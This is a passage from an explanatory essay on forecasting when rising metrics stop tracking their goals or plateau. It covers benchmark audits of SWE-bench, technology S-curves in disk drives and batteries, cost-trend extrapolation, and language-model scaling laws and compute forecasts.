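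The audit also found errors that raised scores. The problems and their solutions are public. OpenAI probed one of its own models and one each from Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description omitted, as well as the software version that introduced the parameter. Scores could therefore rise or stall without any change in a model's ability to write software.

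OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder set, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited that set also, and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated process with human supervision judged 200 of the problems broken, while a separate team of engineers counted 249.

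If models had failed every broken problem, the best possible score would have been 73 per cent by the first count and 66 per cent by the engineers' count. The best model scored 80.3 per cent, so it passed at least 56 broken problems by the first count and at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some of those passes may reflect real skill at guessing what a vague problem required. Others may be false, because some tests were loose enough to accept an incomplete fix. The engineers chose loose tests as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the whole set.

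OpenAI has a commercial interest in which benchmarks people trust, since its models compete on them. But it gained little by retracting its own advice, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the older set "Flawed". The slow curve on one benchmark and the steep curve on the other were both poor guides to progress in programming, and engineers discovered this only by reading individual problems.

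### Predicting the turning point

A forecaster can predict when a rising metric will start to do harm only if someone measures the goal at least occasionally. A few measurements can be enough when the shape of the curve is known. In the best-of-n formula, R/d = a − b d is a straight line, so two measurements determine both constants. A forecaster with exact measurements of the true reward at 2 and 10 samples could calculate that the peak lies near 150 samples.

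Small measurement errors greatly change the predicted peak. If the measurement at 10 samples is 5 per cent too low, the prediction drops to about 50 samples, and if it is 5 per cent too high, it rises to about 900. But the curve is flat near the top, so either prediction would still give a good place to stop. Stopping at 50 samples would lose about 2 per cent of the best possible reward, and stopping at 900 about 4 per cent.

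For blood sugar, nobody had a formula to fit, and the goal was much harder to measure. In ACCORD, there was about one extra death for every 95 patients given intensive treatment over three and a half years. A doctor who treated 100 patients the same way would have seen their blood tests improve and perhaps one more death than usual, which would have given her no reason to stop.

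## Whether a plateau can be forecast from the curve itself

A forecaster often has only a graph of the metric so far, with no measurements of the goal, the side effects or the bottleneck. According to a popular theory of technology, that graph is usually S-shaped. Improvement is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the technology nears a ceiling. If the theory is right, someone who spots the bend in the middle of the S can predict the plateau.

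### Foster's S-curve

Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, brought the theory to managers in his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. Gans, Kearney and colleagues (2020) summarise his reasoning in *Choosing Technology*. People working on a new technology spend their early effort finding out what doesn't work, so performance hardly improves. Once they have learned enough, each unit of research brings a large gain. The gains shrink again when the technology nears its physical limits or those of its basic design.

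The curve is steepest at its inflection point, and after that each unit of effort adds less than the one before. Foster advised managers to treat this point as the signal to start moving research to a successor technology. A firm that waited until its old technology had visibly stopped improving would find newcomers already well ahead in developing the new one.

West gave his farmer similar advice, to move capital to the next field once it would return more. The S-curve makes that advice harder to follow, because returns to a new technology start low. Suppose an old technology has a ceiling of 100 and stands at 80, while a new one has a ceiling of 1,000 and stands at 5. If both follow the most common S-curve formula with a growth rate of 1, the old technology is gaining 16 per unit of effort and the new one about 5. A manager who compared only those two numbers would stay with the old one.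 To see that switching is worthwhile, she has to know, while the new technology is still near the bottom of its curve, that its ceiling is much higher.

### Two curves that start alike

The most common S-curve formula is the logistic. With a growth rate of 1, it is

y = K / (1 + e^(−(t − m))),

where y is the metric, K is the ceiling, t is time or effort, and m is the midpoint, where the metric reaches half its ceiling and the curve has its inflection point. The table compares a technology that will stop at 100 with one that will stop at 1,000.

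| t | Ceiling 100, midpoint 5 | Ceiling 1,000, midpoint 7.3 | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.83 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 4.74 | 4.97 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 26.9 | 35.6 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 50 | 91 | 1.82 |
| 10 | 99 | 937 | 9.43 |

Up to t = 2, measurement errors of 5 per cent would hide the difference between the two technologies. By t = 5 the difference is obvious, but the first technology is already halfway to its ceiling.

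The algebra shows why. Well before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the formula is close to

y ≈ K e^(−m) e^t.

Early data therefore determine the product K e^(−m), but not the ceiling K and the midpoint m separately. Multiplying the ceiling by ten and moving the midpoint 2.3 units later (the natural logarithm of 10) leaves the early curve almost unchanged. An exponential with no ceiling fits about as well.

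The ceiling can be estimated more precisely as growth slows. On a logistic curve, the proportional growth rate is 1 − y/K, where y is the metric and K is its ceiling, so the rate falls linearly as y rises and reaches zero at the ceiling. Suppose a forecaster knows that growth started at a rate of 1 and can measure the current rate to within 0.05. If the true ceiling is 100 and the metric stands at 5, the true rate is 0.95. A measurement of 0.95 is consistent with any rate from 0.90 to 1, and so with any ceiling from 50 to infinity. When the metric stands at 50, the same precision puts the ceiling between 91 and 111.

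A manager would learn much less by watching the size of each year's gain. In the curve with a ceiling of 100, the metric gains 15 between t = 3 and t = 4, then 23 in each of the next two periods, then 15 again. The gain first shrinks in the period ending at t = 7, when the technology has reached 88 per cent of its ceiling. If she waits for that sign before following Foster's advice, she will have lost most of the time he wanted to give her.

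In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) fitted some 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data with different amounts of noise. As a rule of thumb, the estimated ceiling is within 20 per cent of the true one, with 90 per cent confidence, if the data cover at least the first half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10 per cent. But a forecaster can't easily check the first condition, because she needs to know the ceiling to tell whether the data cover half the curve.

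The rule also assumes that the technology follows a logistic curve. Another S-shaped curve, the Gompertz, has its inflection point at about 37 per cent of the ceiling instead of 50. A forecaster who correctly identifies an inflection at y = 50 will predict a ceiling of 100 from the logistic and about 136 from the Gompertz. Data from the first half of the curve may fit both models.

### Ferrite heads

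Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School tested Foster's advice on the disk-drive industry in two 1992 papers. The first, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve, Part I*, is about components. Its main case is the head, which reads and writes data on a spinning magnetic disk. Manufacturers originally made heads from ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, and judged them partly by recording density, the number of bits a drive could fit on a square inch of disk. Engineers who expected ferrite to reach its limit developed thin-film heads, using methods borrowed from chip manufacturing.

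IBM stopped using ferrite heads at a density of about 3.5 million bits per square inch. Hitachi and Fujitsu kept improving them to 27 million and 30 million, roughly eight times as much. If ferrite itself had set the limit, the three firms should have reached it at similar densities. Someone forecasting from perfect records of IBM's heads alone would have missed three further doublings in density.

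At two firms, managers expected ferrite heads to mature and moved engineers to thin-film heads, and the density achieved with ferrite heads then levelled off. In the formula for research effort, with λ equal to 1, cutting effort by 90 per cent cuts the growth rate by 90 per cent. On a graph of density against time, the slowdown looks the same as if the technology had suddenly become ten times harder to improve. Foster's theory is about performance for a given amount of effort, so a graph against time is a poor test of it unless someone also records the effort.

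The density at which IBM stopped extending ferrite heads doesn't show that it made a mistake, because thin-film heads eventually replaced ferrite and a firm may reasonably switch before it has to. Christensen therefore also looked at market share, and found that firms which switched early gained no advantage over firms which kept extending ferrite. This is evidence against Foster's warning that firms which stay too long lose to those that move, though the comparison can't isolate the effect of timing because market share also depends on price, reliability and much else. Established firms were also better than newcomers at developing new component technology, contrary to what Foster expected.

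Christensen accepted that the S-curve is useful for describing how an industry replaces one technology with another, and progress in individual components followed an S-curve. But he objected to managers using the curve to decide when their own firm should switch, because it flattened at such different levels in different firms.

*Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992) found that newcomers had an advantage in architectural innovation, which changes how the components of a product fit together. The main examples are smaller disk drives. At first they held less data than the drives they later replaced, and their makers sold them to computer manufacturers who cared more about size. A forecaster who compared S-curves for capacity alone would have judged each new design inferior, because those curves left out size.

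### Curves that firms choose

Gans and colleagues go further than Christensen. They notice a paradox in the usual account, which treats the S-curve as a fact about a technology but explains its shape by firms' decisions to explore first and later exploit what they have learned. They propose treating the S-curve as an "envelope of potential outcomes", within which each firm's choices determine its path.

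Better Place and Tesla, two electric-car companies, both relied on lithium-ion batteries in the late 2000s. Better Place designed its business around the batteries as they were, expensive and slow to charge, and built stations where drivers could swap empty batteries for full ones. It sold fewer than 1,500 cars, and its owners liquidated it in 2013 after investors had put in more than $1 billion. Tesla started with a luxury car, whose buyers would tolerate a costly battery, and kept developing the technology. The cost of lithium-ion batteries fell by 90 per cent between 2010 and 2018.

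Someone who extrapolated from Better Place's cars would have badly underestimated lithium-ion batteries. The comparison is weaker evidence that Tesla's strategy caused the difference, because the companies differed in many other ways and the economists chose the pair knowing how it ended. Gans and colleagues also say that strategy, "not fundamental physical limits", constrains innovation in the long run. That is too strong as a general claim, because processor clock speed hit a heat limit that no firm could avoid by exploring longer.

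### Steps and waits

Sood and Tellis (2005), in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, checked whether technologies follow S-curves. The performance records they collected for 14 technologies in four markets did not fit a single S-curve. Performance typically stayed flat for a long time, jumped sharply, and went flat again. In the subtitle of a 2004 working paper on 23 technologies, *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution*, they had raised the possibility that the S-curve was a self-fulfilling prophecy.

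They also found that the performance curves of rival technologies could cross more than once. In computer monitors, liquid-crystal displays first overtook cathode-ray tubes on resolution in 1996. Sony kept investing in tubes, which regained the lead for a few years and then lost it decisively in 2001. Samsung had backed liquid crystals and became the world's largest maker of those monitors. The firm that moved early did win, as Foster would have predicted, but in 1999 a manager at Sony could have pointed to the graph as proof that tubes still had the higher maximum resolution.

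Sood, James and colleagues (2012) turned the idea into a forecasting model in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*. Their step-and-wait model gives each technology a typical step size and a typical wait between steps. It estimates these from both the technology's own history and the histories of the others, which matters when a technology has taken only a few steps. The estimates vary widely. Incandescent bulbs improved by about 12 per cent every 20 years, and magnetic storage by about 42 per cent every 15 months.

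The researchers had usable data on 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, printers and car batteries. For each technology, they recorded how well the best product on sale each year performed on the attribute buyers cared about most, such as lumens per watt for lamps. They fitted each model to all but the last five years of data, then compared its forecasts for those years with what happened. These are the results for models that used only the performance records.

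| Forecasting method | Median error | Equivalent factor |
|---|---|---|
| Step and wait | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| No change from the last observation | 0.24 | 1.27 |
| Logistic S-curve | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| Exponential growth | 0.45 | 1.57 |

The error is the gap between the logarithm of the forecast and the logarithm of actual performance. The researchers averaged it over the five years for each technology, then took the median across technologies. The logarithms appear to be natural ones, like those the paper uses to convert Moore's law into a growth rate. If so, an error of 0.24 means the forecast was typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.27. The logistic S-curve did slightly worse than assuming nothing would change.

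The sample is too small to put much weight on the difference between 0.24 and 0.27. With 25 technologies, each median is just the thirteenth-ranked error, so swapping a few technologies could easily reverse the order. There are also fewer than 25 independent tests, because technologies in the same market tended to behave alike and the last five years fell in much the same period for every technology, roughly 2005 to 2009. The exponential's larger error is harder to dismiss.

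A median also hides the largest errors. Sood and colleagues improved their step-and-wait model by adding information such as the year a technology appeared and the number of its competitors, which cut its median error to 0.13. The improved model was the most accurate of eight, or tied for most accurate, on 10 of the 25 technologies. It was still wrong by a factor of about 4 on light-emitting diodes and about 5 on magneto-optical storage. All eight models were wrong by a factor of at least 3 on light-emitting diodes, most likely because the diodes improved much faster than any of them predicted. The step-and-wait model did well when performance changed little, but it was much worse at forecasting large jumps, which a manager deciding whether to abandon a technology most needs to know about.

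The study had no figures for research spending, so it can't show whether a wait ended because engineers solved a problem or because a firm started paying them to work on it.

If technologies do move in steps, a plateau is weak evidence of a ceiling. Suppose performance doubles in sudden steps that arrive at random, once every ten years on average. The chance of a flat decade is then e^(−1), or 37 per cent. A forecaster who had put the chance that the technology had reached its ceiling at 10 per cent should raise it after ten flat years to

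0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.37) ≈ 0.23.

After twenty flat years the figure is 45 per cent. She would still have slightly better than even odds of seeing another step.

### Extrapolating a trend, with error bars

Other researchers are more optimistic about extrapolation. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected cost and production records for 62 technologies and tested six proposed laws by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available at some past date and checking it against what followed.

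The most accurate law was Theodore Wright's 1936 proposal that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Moore's law, in the general form that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as accurate. Errors grew gradually with the length of the forecast. According to the abstract, as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), the square root of the logarithmic error rose linearly, typically by 2.5 per cent a year.

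Wright's law and Moore's law usually give similar forecasts because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts cost by 20 per cent, then cost falls by 20 per cent every two years, as Moore's law would also predict. Their forecasts diverge when production stops growing. Suppose a factory has made 100 units and goes on making 50 a year. Its next doubling of cumulative production takes two years, the one after that four, and the one after that eight. Under Wright's law, the fall in cost slows sharply, even though the technology is no closer to any physical limit. Forecasting this plateau would therefore require a forecast of production.

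Knowing future production improves cost forecasts less than one might expect. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two laws again, giving Wright's law the actual later production figures. The errors of Wright's law were highly correlated with those of Moore's law, so most of the error comes from something that neither law includes.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how far a forecaster should trust such a trend. They begin with three ways of generating electricity. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Nuclear power has roughly doubled or tripled in cost since the first commercial plants. The cost of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330, from $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82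 in 2013. Farmer and Lafond used records for 53 technologies to measure how often costs depart from trend and by how much, which addresses the possible objection that these trends could reverse at any time.

They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation K (here not the ceiling of a logistic). Shocks are permanent, so next year's change starts from this year's cost. To forecast the log cost τ years ahead, they add τ times its average yearly change so far to its latest value.

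Such a forecast can go wrong in two ways. The shocks of the next τ years add up to a variance of τK². The forecaster may also have misjudged the drift, which she estimated from only m past changes, and over τ years that mistake adds a variance of τ²K²/m. The total is

K² (τ + τ²/m).

The table applies this to a technology with a drift of −0.10 a year, yearly shocks of 0.15 and 20 years of past changes. It assumes the shocks are independent and normally distributed, and sets today's cost at 100.

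| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range with about two-thirds probability | Chance that cost is no lower than today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 78–106 | 26% |
| 5 | 61 | 42–88 | 9% |
| 10 | 37 | 21–66 | 4% |
| 20 | 14 | 5–35 | 2% |

The last column gives the forecast probability of a plateau. Farmer and Lafond's fuller model also lets good and bad years cluster, which widens the ranges. They used it to estimate a roughly 5 per cent chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Experts had often done worse without a trend to anchor them. For several decades, for example, forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

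The random walk model has no ceiling and the same drift in every future year, so nothing in it makes progress slow down as a technology matures. Farmer and Lafond defend it by its forecasting record. Some of their 53 technologies changed trend abruptly, and their results include the resulting errors, but such breaks were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless. This record may make the method look somewhat better than it is, because people are more likely to keep long-term cost data for technologies that went on succeeding.

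### Reconciling the findings

Sood and colleagues found that exponential growth was the worst of the four methods in the table of forecasting errors, while Farmer, Lafond, Nagy and their co-authors found trends useful. They disagree less than they seem to. Sood and colleagues reject Moore's law and Kryder's law (the claim that hard drive density doubles about every 13 months) as universal rates, and report that magnetic storage took 28 months to double. Farmer and Lafond also avoid a universal rate by estimating a separate one for each technology.

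This can't be the whole explanation, because the exponential model that Sood and colleagues tested had a separate rate for each technology too. They also adjusted the model to start from the last observation, as Farmer and Lafond do.

The length of the forecast probably matters more. The technology that doubles in random steps about once a decade has a 61 per cent chance of no step in the next five years, so a forecast of no change will usually be exactly right. The average trend implies a 41 per cent improvement over the same period, which will never be exactly right because performance either stays the same or at least doubles. Over fifty years, the chance of no step is below 1 per cent. A forecast of no change would then miss about five doublings, or a 32-fold improvement, while the trend would usually come much closer. Median error over five years therefore favours a forecast of no change,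 even for a technology that improves greatly over fifty.

In the blog post *Moore, Kryder vs. SAW* (2013), the author, who uses Kryder's law to model the cost of long-term data storage, asks whether the step-and-wait results mean he should change models. An archive that has to buy disks next year needs to know whether a step is due, while one budgeting for the next half-century needs a good estimate of the average rate of improvement.

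The two groups also measured different things. One tracked the performance of the best product on sale, which stays flat in years when no one releases a better one. The other tracked unit cost, which can fall a little every year as factories cut waste and suppliers lower their prices, even if the product never changes. Smooth trends are therefore easier to find in unit cost.

The forecast also depends on how broadly the forecaster defines the technology. Koh and Magee compiled records going back more than 100 years for storing, transporting and transforming energy, following each function through every technology that served it. Improvement was continual and roughly exponential, without sudden jumps even when one technology displaced another. *The real cost of sequencing* similarly explains the long trends in transistors and hard drives as several S-curves added together. If each successor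 has ten times the ceiling of the last and takes over ten years later, the best available performance grows by an average of 26 per cent a year, even though every technology in the series plateaus.

A forecaster in 1980 could have correctly predicted that ferrite heads would eventually stop improving, but would have been wrong to conclude that disk drives would stop too. A graph of ferrite density contains no information about the thin-film heads that replaced them, so to predict the density of disk drives, the forecaster would have had to find out what engineers were trying next. Forecasts of a plateau in AI can fail in the same way if developers move to a different input.

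## Training compute in AI: scaling laws and the forecasts of a plateau

Forecasters usually have to guess the shape of a returns curve, but researchers have measured it for language models. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. These show steeply diminishing returns, and since 2020 several people have concluded from such curves that progress would soon stall or become unaffordable.

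### What it costs to halve the error

The loss measures the model's error, and it falls as the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The model typically gives the right token a probability of e^(−6), or 0.25 per cent, at a loss of 6, and e^(−3), or 5 per cent, at a loss of 3.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a small power of each input, provided the other inputs were plentiful. For compute the exponent was 0.05, so doubling compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966. Halving the loss takes twenty doublings, because 0.05 × 20 = 1, which means about a million times as much compute (2^20).

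| Input | Exponent | Fall in loss when the input doubles | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.050 | 3.4% | 1,050,000 times |
| Model size | 0.076 | 5.1% | 9,100 times |
| Data | 0.095 | 6.4% | 1,500 times |

### Size, data and the floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with three terms:

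loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

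Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any increase on model size. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size. Their formula gives these losses for the two models.

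| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Total | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher had too little training text, much as the Kansas corn had too little phosphate. Even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would only have matched Chinchilla's loss of 1.94. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points above Gopher.

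The floor also changes how steep the returns look. If developers split compute optimally, the part of the loss above the floor falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), which is −0.154. Halving that part takes about 90 times more compute, rather than a million times more. Once a model's total loss is below 3.38, halving it is impossible because the result would be below the floor.

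Both formulas closely fit the training runs used to derive them, but that is a weaker test than predicting other runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fits the Chinchilla formula to the cheaper runs in Hoffmann and colleagues' data and uses it to predict the more expensive ones. The predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the two groups widens.

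### The scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people should find these curves both impressive and unimpressive. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, the required compute then rises with the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable if the computation it needs grows that fast. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Ord points out that in most of life, people who put in 70 times the resources would expect a visible improvement.

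He adds that the Chinchilla results look even worse, because their curve bends away from a power law as compute grows. But the curve would bend this way if the loss had a floor, even if the part above the floor kept falling as a power of compute, so the bend alone doesn't show that useful progress is getting harder at a faster rate.

Yearly progress has still been impressive because developers kept paying for more compute. Ord cites estimates that training compute grew fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third, which together amount to a twelvefold yearly increase in effective compute. He thinks the growth in compute should count as a cost, but one that could still be worth paying. Companies had room to spend thousands of times more than they had on the largest earlier experiments, and a system that could do much of the world's work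 would be enormously valuable.

The formula for the stopping point supports him on this, since it allows very large spending even when the exponent is very small. At that point the input costs a v x^(a−1) per unit, so total spending on it is a × v x^a, or a times the total value of the metric. Ord's measure of accuracy has a = 0.05. If value rises in proportion to accuracy, a developer should keep buying compute until it costs 5 per cent of what the model is worth, which is $50 billion for a model worth $1 trillion. Ord thinks value may well rise faster than accuracy, in which case the developer should spend a larger share.

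### Whether better algorithms change the exponent

Ord also claims that algorithmic progress doesn't change the basic problem. In his formula, compute equals a constant times accuracy to the 20th power, and a year of research lowers only the constant. Reaching any given accuracy then takes a third of the compute, but doubling accuracy still multiplies the compute by a million. Lowering the exponent would help more at large scale. If it fell from 20 to 19, doubling accuracy would multiply the compute by about half a million instead.

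*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) supports him. When the researchers let the scaling exponents in their statistical model change over time, the exponents barely changed, and most of the measured progress came from the constant. A version of the model that relied on changing exponents predicted held-out results about as well as versions with no algorithmic progress.

But switching from Kaplan and colleagues' advice to Hoffmann and colleagues' was itself an algorithmic improvement, and it did not reduce the compute needed by a constant factor. From about 2020 to 2022, many developers trained their models on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of model size. The next table shows how much less compute they would have needed to reach the same loss with the best split between model size and amount of training text, calculated with the Chinchilla formula.

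| Model trained on 300 billion tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Saving from the best split |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3 times |
| Gopher, 280 billion parameters | 5.0 × 10^23 | 4 times |
| A model ten times Gopher's size | 5.0 × 10^24 | 21 times |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) classes this change as one whose benefit depends on scale, even though it doesn't alter the exponents. The paper also plots a difference in scaling between a modern transformer, the design behind current language models, and an LSTM, a kind of network that transformers replaced. Ord's claim therefore seems to describe the many small refinements to transformers well, but the largest advances poorly. An improvement that helps only at large scale is also easy to miss in small experiments, so it would be risky to assume that no more remain to be found.

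### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Loss is a proxy for what models can do, and developers rarely publish it for their best systems. Benchmark scores are public, but a benchmark usually becomes too easy within a year or two. To get round this problem, the research group Epoch AI built the ECI, which Cunningham and colleagues used.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model gets a capability number, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. The predicted score is

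score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If the slope is 3, a model half a unit better scores 82 per cent, one a unit better scores 95, and one a unit and a half better scores 99. A computer searches for the values of capability, difficulty and slope that best reproduce the known scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that never took the same test if other models link their tests. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

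The scale has no natural zero or unit. Ho and colleagues set one easy benchmark's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The published index uses the same approach on a more readable scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). On the original scale, the best available model improved by about 0.55 units a year (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

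A single capability number leaves out differences between skills. Anthropic's models do better on SWE-bench Verified than their capability numbers predict and worse on a benchmark that uses images. The benchmarks behind the number lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and any errors in them affect it, including the flawed problems that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Splitting one benchmark into two would also double its weight.

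### How fast algorithms improve

Ho and colleagues also used their scale to estimate algorithmic progress. They assumed that capability equals k times the natural logarithm of training compute, plus a number b that rises as algorithms improve. They estimated k from families of models that Meta had trained with the same method at different sizes. They estimated the yearly rise in b by measuring how much the best models improved from period to period and subtracting the part that extra compute explains. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

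| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times | 2–10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times | 1–10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times | 7–50 |

Their central estimate, with k at 0.168, is a sixfold fall each year, but their data are consistent with anything from no improvement to fiftyfold. They measure algorithmic progress as what remains after subtracting the effect of compute, so a lower estimate of k raises the estimate of algorithmic progress. They are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. Their method also assumes that k never changes, which is close to Ord's claim about the exponent, so the estimate can't be evidence for that claim. They say that algorithms might have improved faster at large scale than at small scale, and that they lacked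 the data to check.

The central figures show roughly where progress came from. If compute grows fourfold a year, it adds 0.168 × ln 4, or 0.23 units, each year, and better algorithms add 0.30. The total of 0.53 is close to the observed 0.55. A steady yearly gain in capability has therefore needed exponential growth in both compute and algorithmic efficiency. Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same 0.39 units but requires ten times as much additional compute as the one before.

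Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, distinguishes the compute in the scaling law from the electricity and equipment needed to supply it. The energy a developer needs is the compute divided by efficiency, which depends on the chips, the precision of the arithmetic, the model's design and the software. As the loss approaches its floor, the compute needed for further progress rises very quickly, so Lu concludes that only repeated doublings of efficiency can keep electricity and equipment needs manageable.

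The table applies his argument to a developer whose yearly energy supply never grows. It shows how much of the loss above the floor remains after ten years, using the exponent of 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues' fit.

| Efficiency | Loss above the floor if one model uses all the compute since the start | If each model uses only one year's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Never improves | 69% | 100% |
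| Doubles every two years | 50% | 59% |
| Doubles every 16 months | 41% | 45% |

Lu adds up all the compute since the start, as in the middle column. Developers usually train new models from scratch, so the last column is probably more realistic. It also supports his point more strongly, because progress there stops altogether if the energy supply is fixed and efficiency doesn't improve. He also uses a smaller exponent, 0.063, which would make every decline slower.

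The efficiency of image-recognition algorithms doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Lu also cites a 280-fold fall in the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 between late 2022 and late 2024, or about four halvings a year. The two figures measure different things, so neither gives a general rate for AI. Lu's word "requires" is too strong while budgets are still growing, as he partly concedes, because developers can buy more chips and power instead of improving efficiency. For several years they did both.

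### Four forecasts of a plateau

Kaplan and colleagues made one of the earliest forecasts of a plateau. If developers followed their advice, the amount of training text would grow slowly as compute increased, and eventually the loss predicted from compute would fall below the lowest loss predicted for that much text. The two predictions crossed at about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, though Kaplan and colleagues allowed for an error of a factor of ten in either direction. They expected their law to fail by that point and conjectured, with heavy caveats, that models might then have extracted all the reliable information in text.

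GPT-4 used about 23 times that amount of compute, and models have kept improving since. Kaplan and colleagues were right that their law would need replacing, but the contradiction they found came mainly from their training recipe, which increased data more slowly than model size. Hoffmann and colleagues later showed that developers should increase the two at the same rate, which removes the slow growth in data that produced the crossing point.

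*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) collected results from 1,058 papers and compared error rates with the compute used. The best system on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, had an error rate of 11.5 per cent. The paper projected that cutting this to 5 per cent would take 100,000 times more compute and cost about $100 billion, compared with $1 million for the existing system.

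The projected cost was extremely sensitive to the method. Thompson and colleagues found that compute rose with about the 14th power of performance when they measured it by the hardware used, but with the 9th power when they counted operations directly. Cutting the error from 11.5 to 5 per cent is a 2.3-fold improvement, which would require about 116,000 times as much compute under the 14th power (2.3^14) and about 1,800 times as much under the 9th (2.3^9). With the smaller increase, the cost would be about $2 billion. An exponential curve fitted the hardware data roughly as well as the power law, but implied a cost of $10^19.

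Thompson and colleagues didn't expect anyone to spend such sums. They forecast that the target would stay out of reach unless researchers found more efficient methods. Two years later the best published error rate on ImageNet was still about 9 per cent, which is consistent with their warning. They also estimated that three years of algorithmic progress cut the compute needed tenfold. At that pace, a 100,000-fold reduction would take fifteen years.

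Their broader forecast, that the cost of compute would soon constrain deep learning in many applications, did worse. GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced shortly before their paper appeared. Developers looked for more efficient methods, as Thompson and colleagues expected, but they also raised their budgets far beyond what had seemed reasonable in 2020. The forecast included a reasonable estimate of the curve in the stopping-point formula but no estimate of v, the value of better models.

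In November 2024, journalists reported that OpenAI and other developers were getting smaller gains than they had hoped for from larger pre-training runs. Many commentators concluded that progress in AI had stalled. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in the best models' capabilities from September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Every model that set a new record in that year was a reasoning model, so the gain came largely from a new way of using compute rather than from larger pre-training runs.

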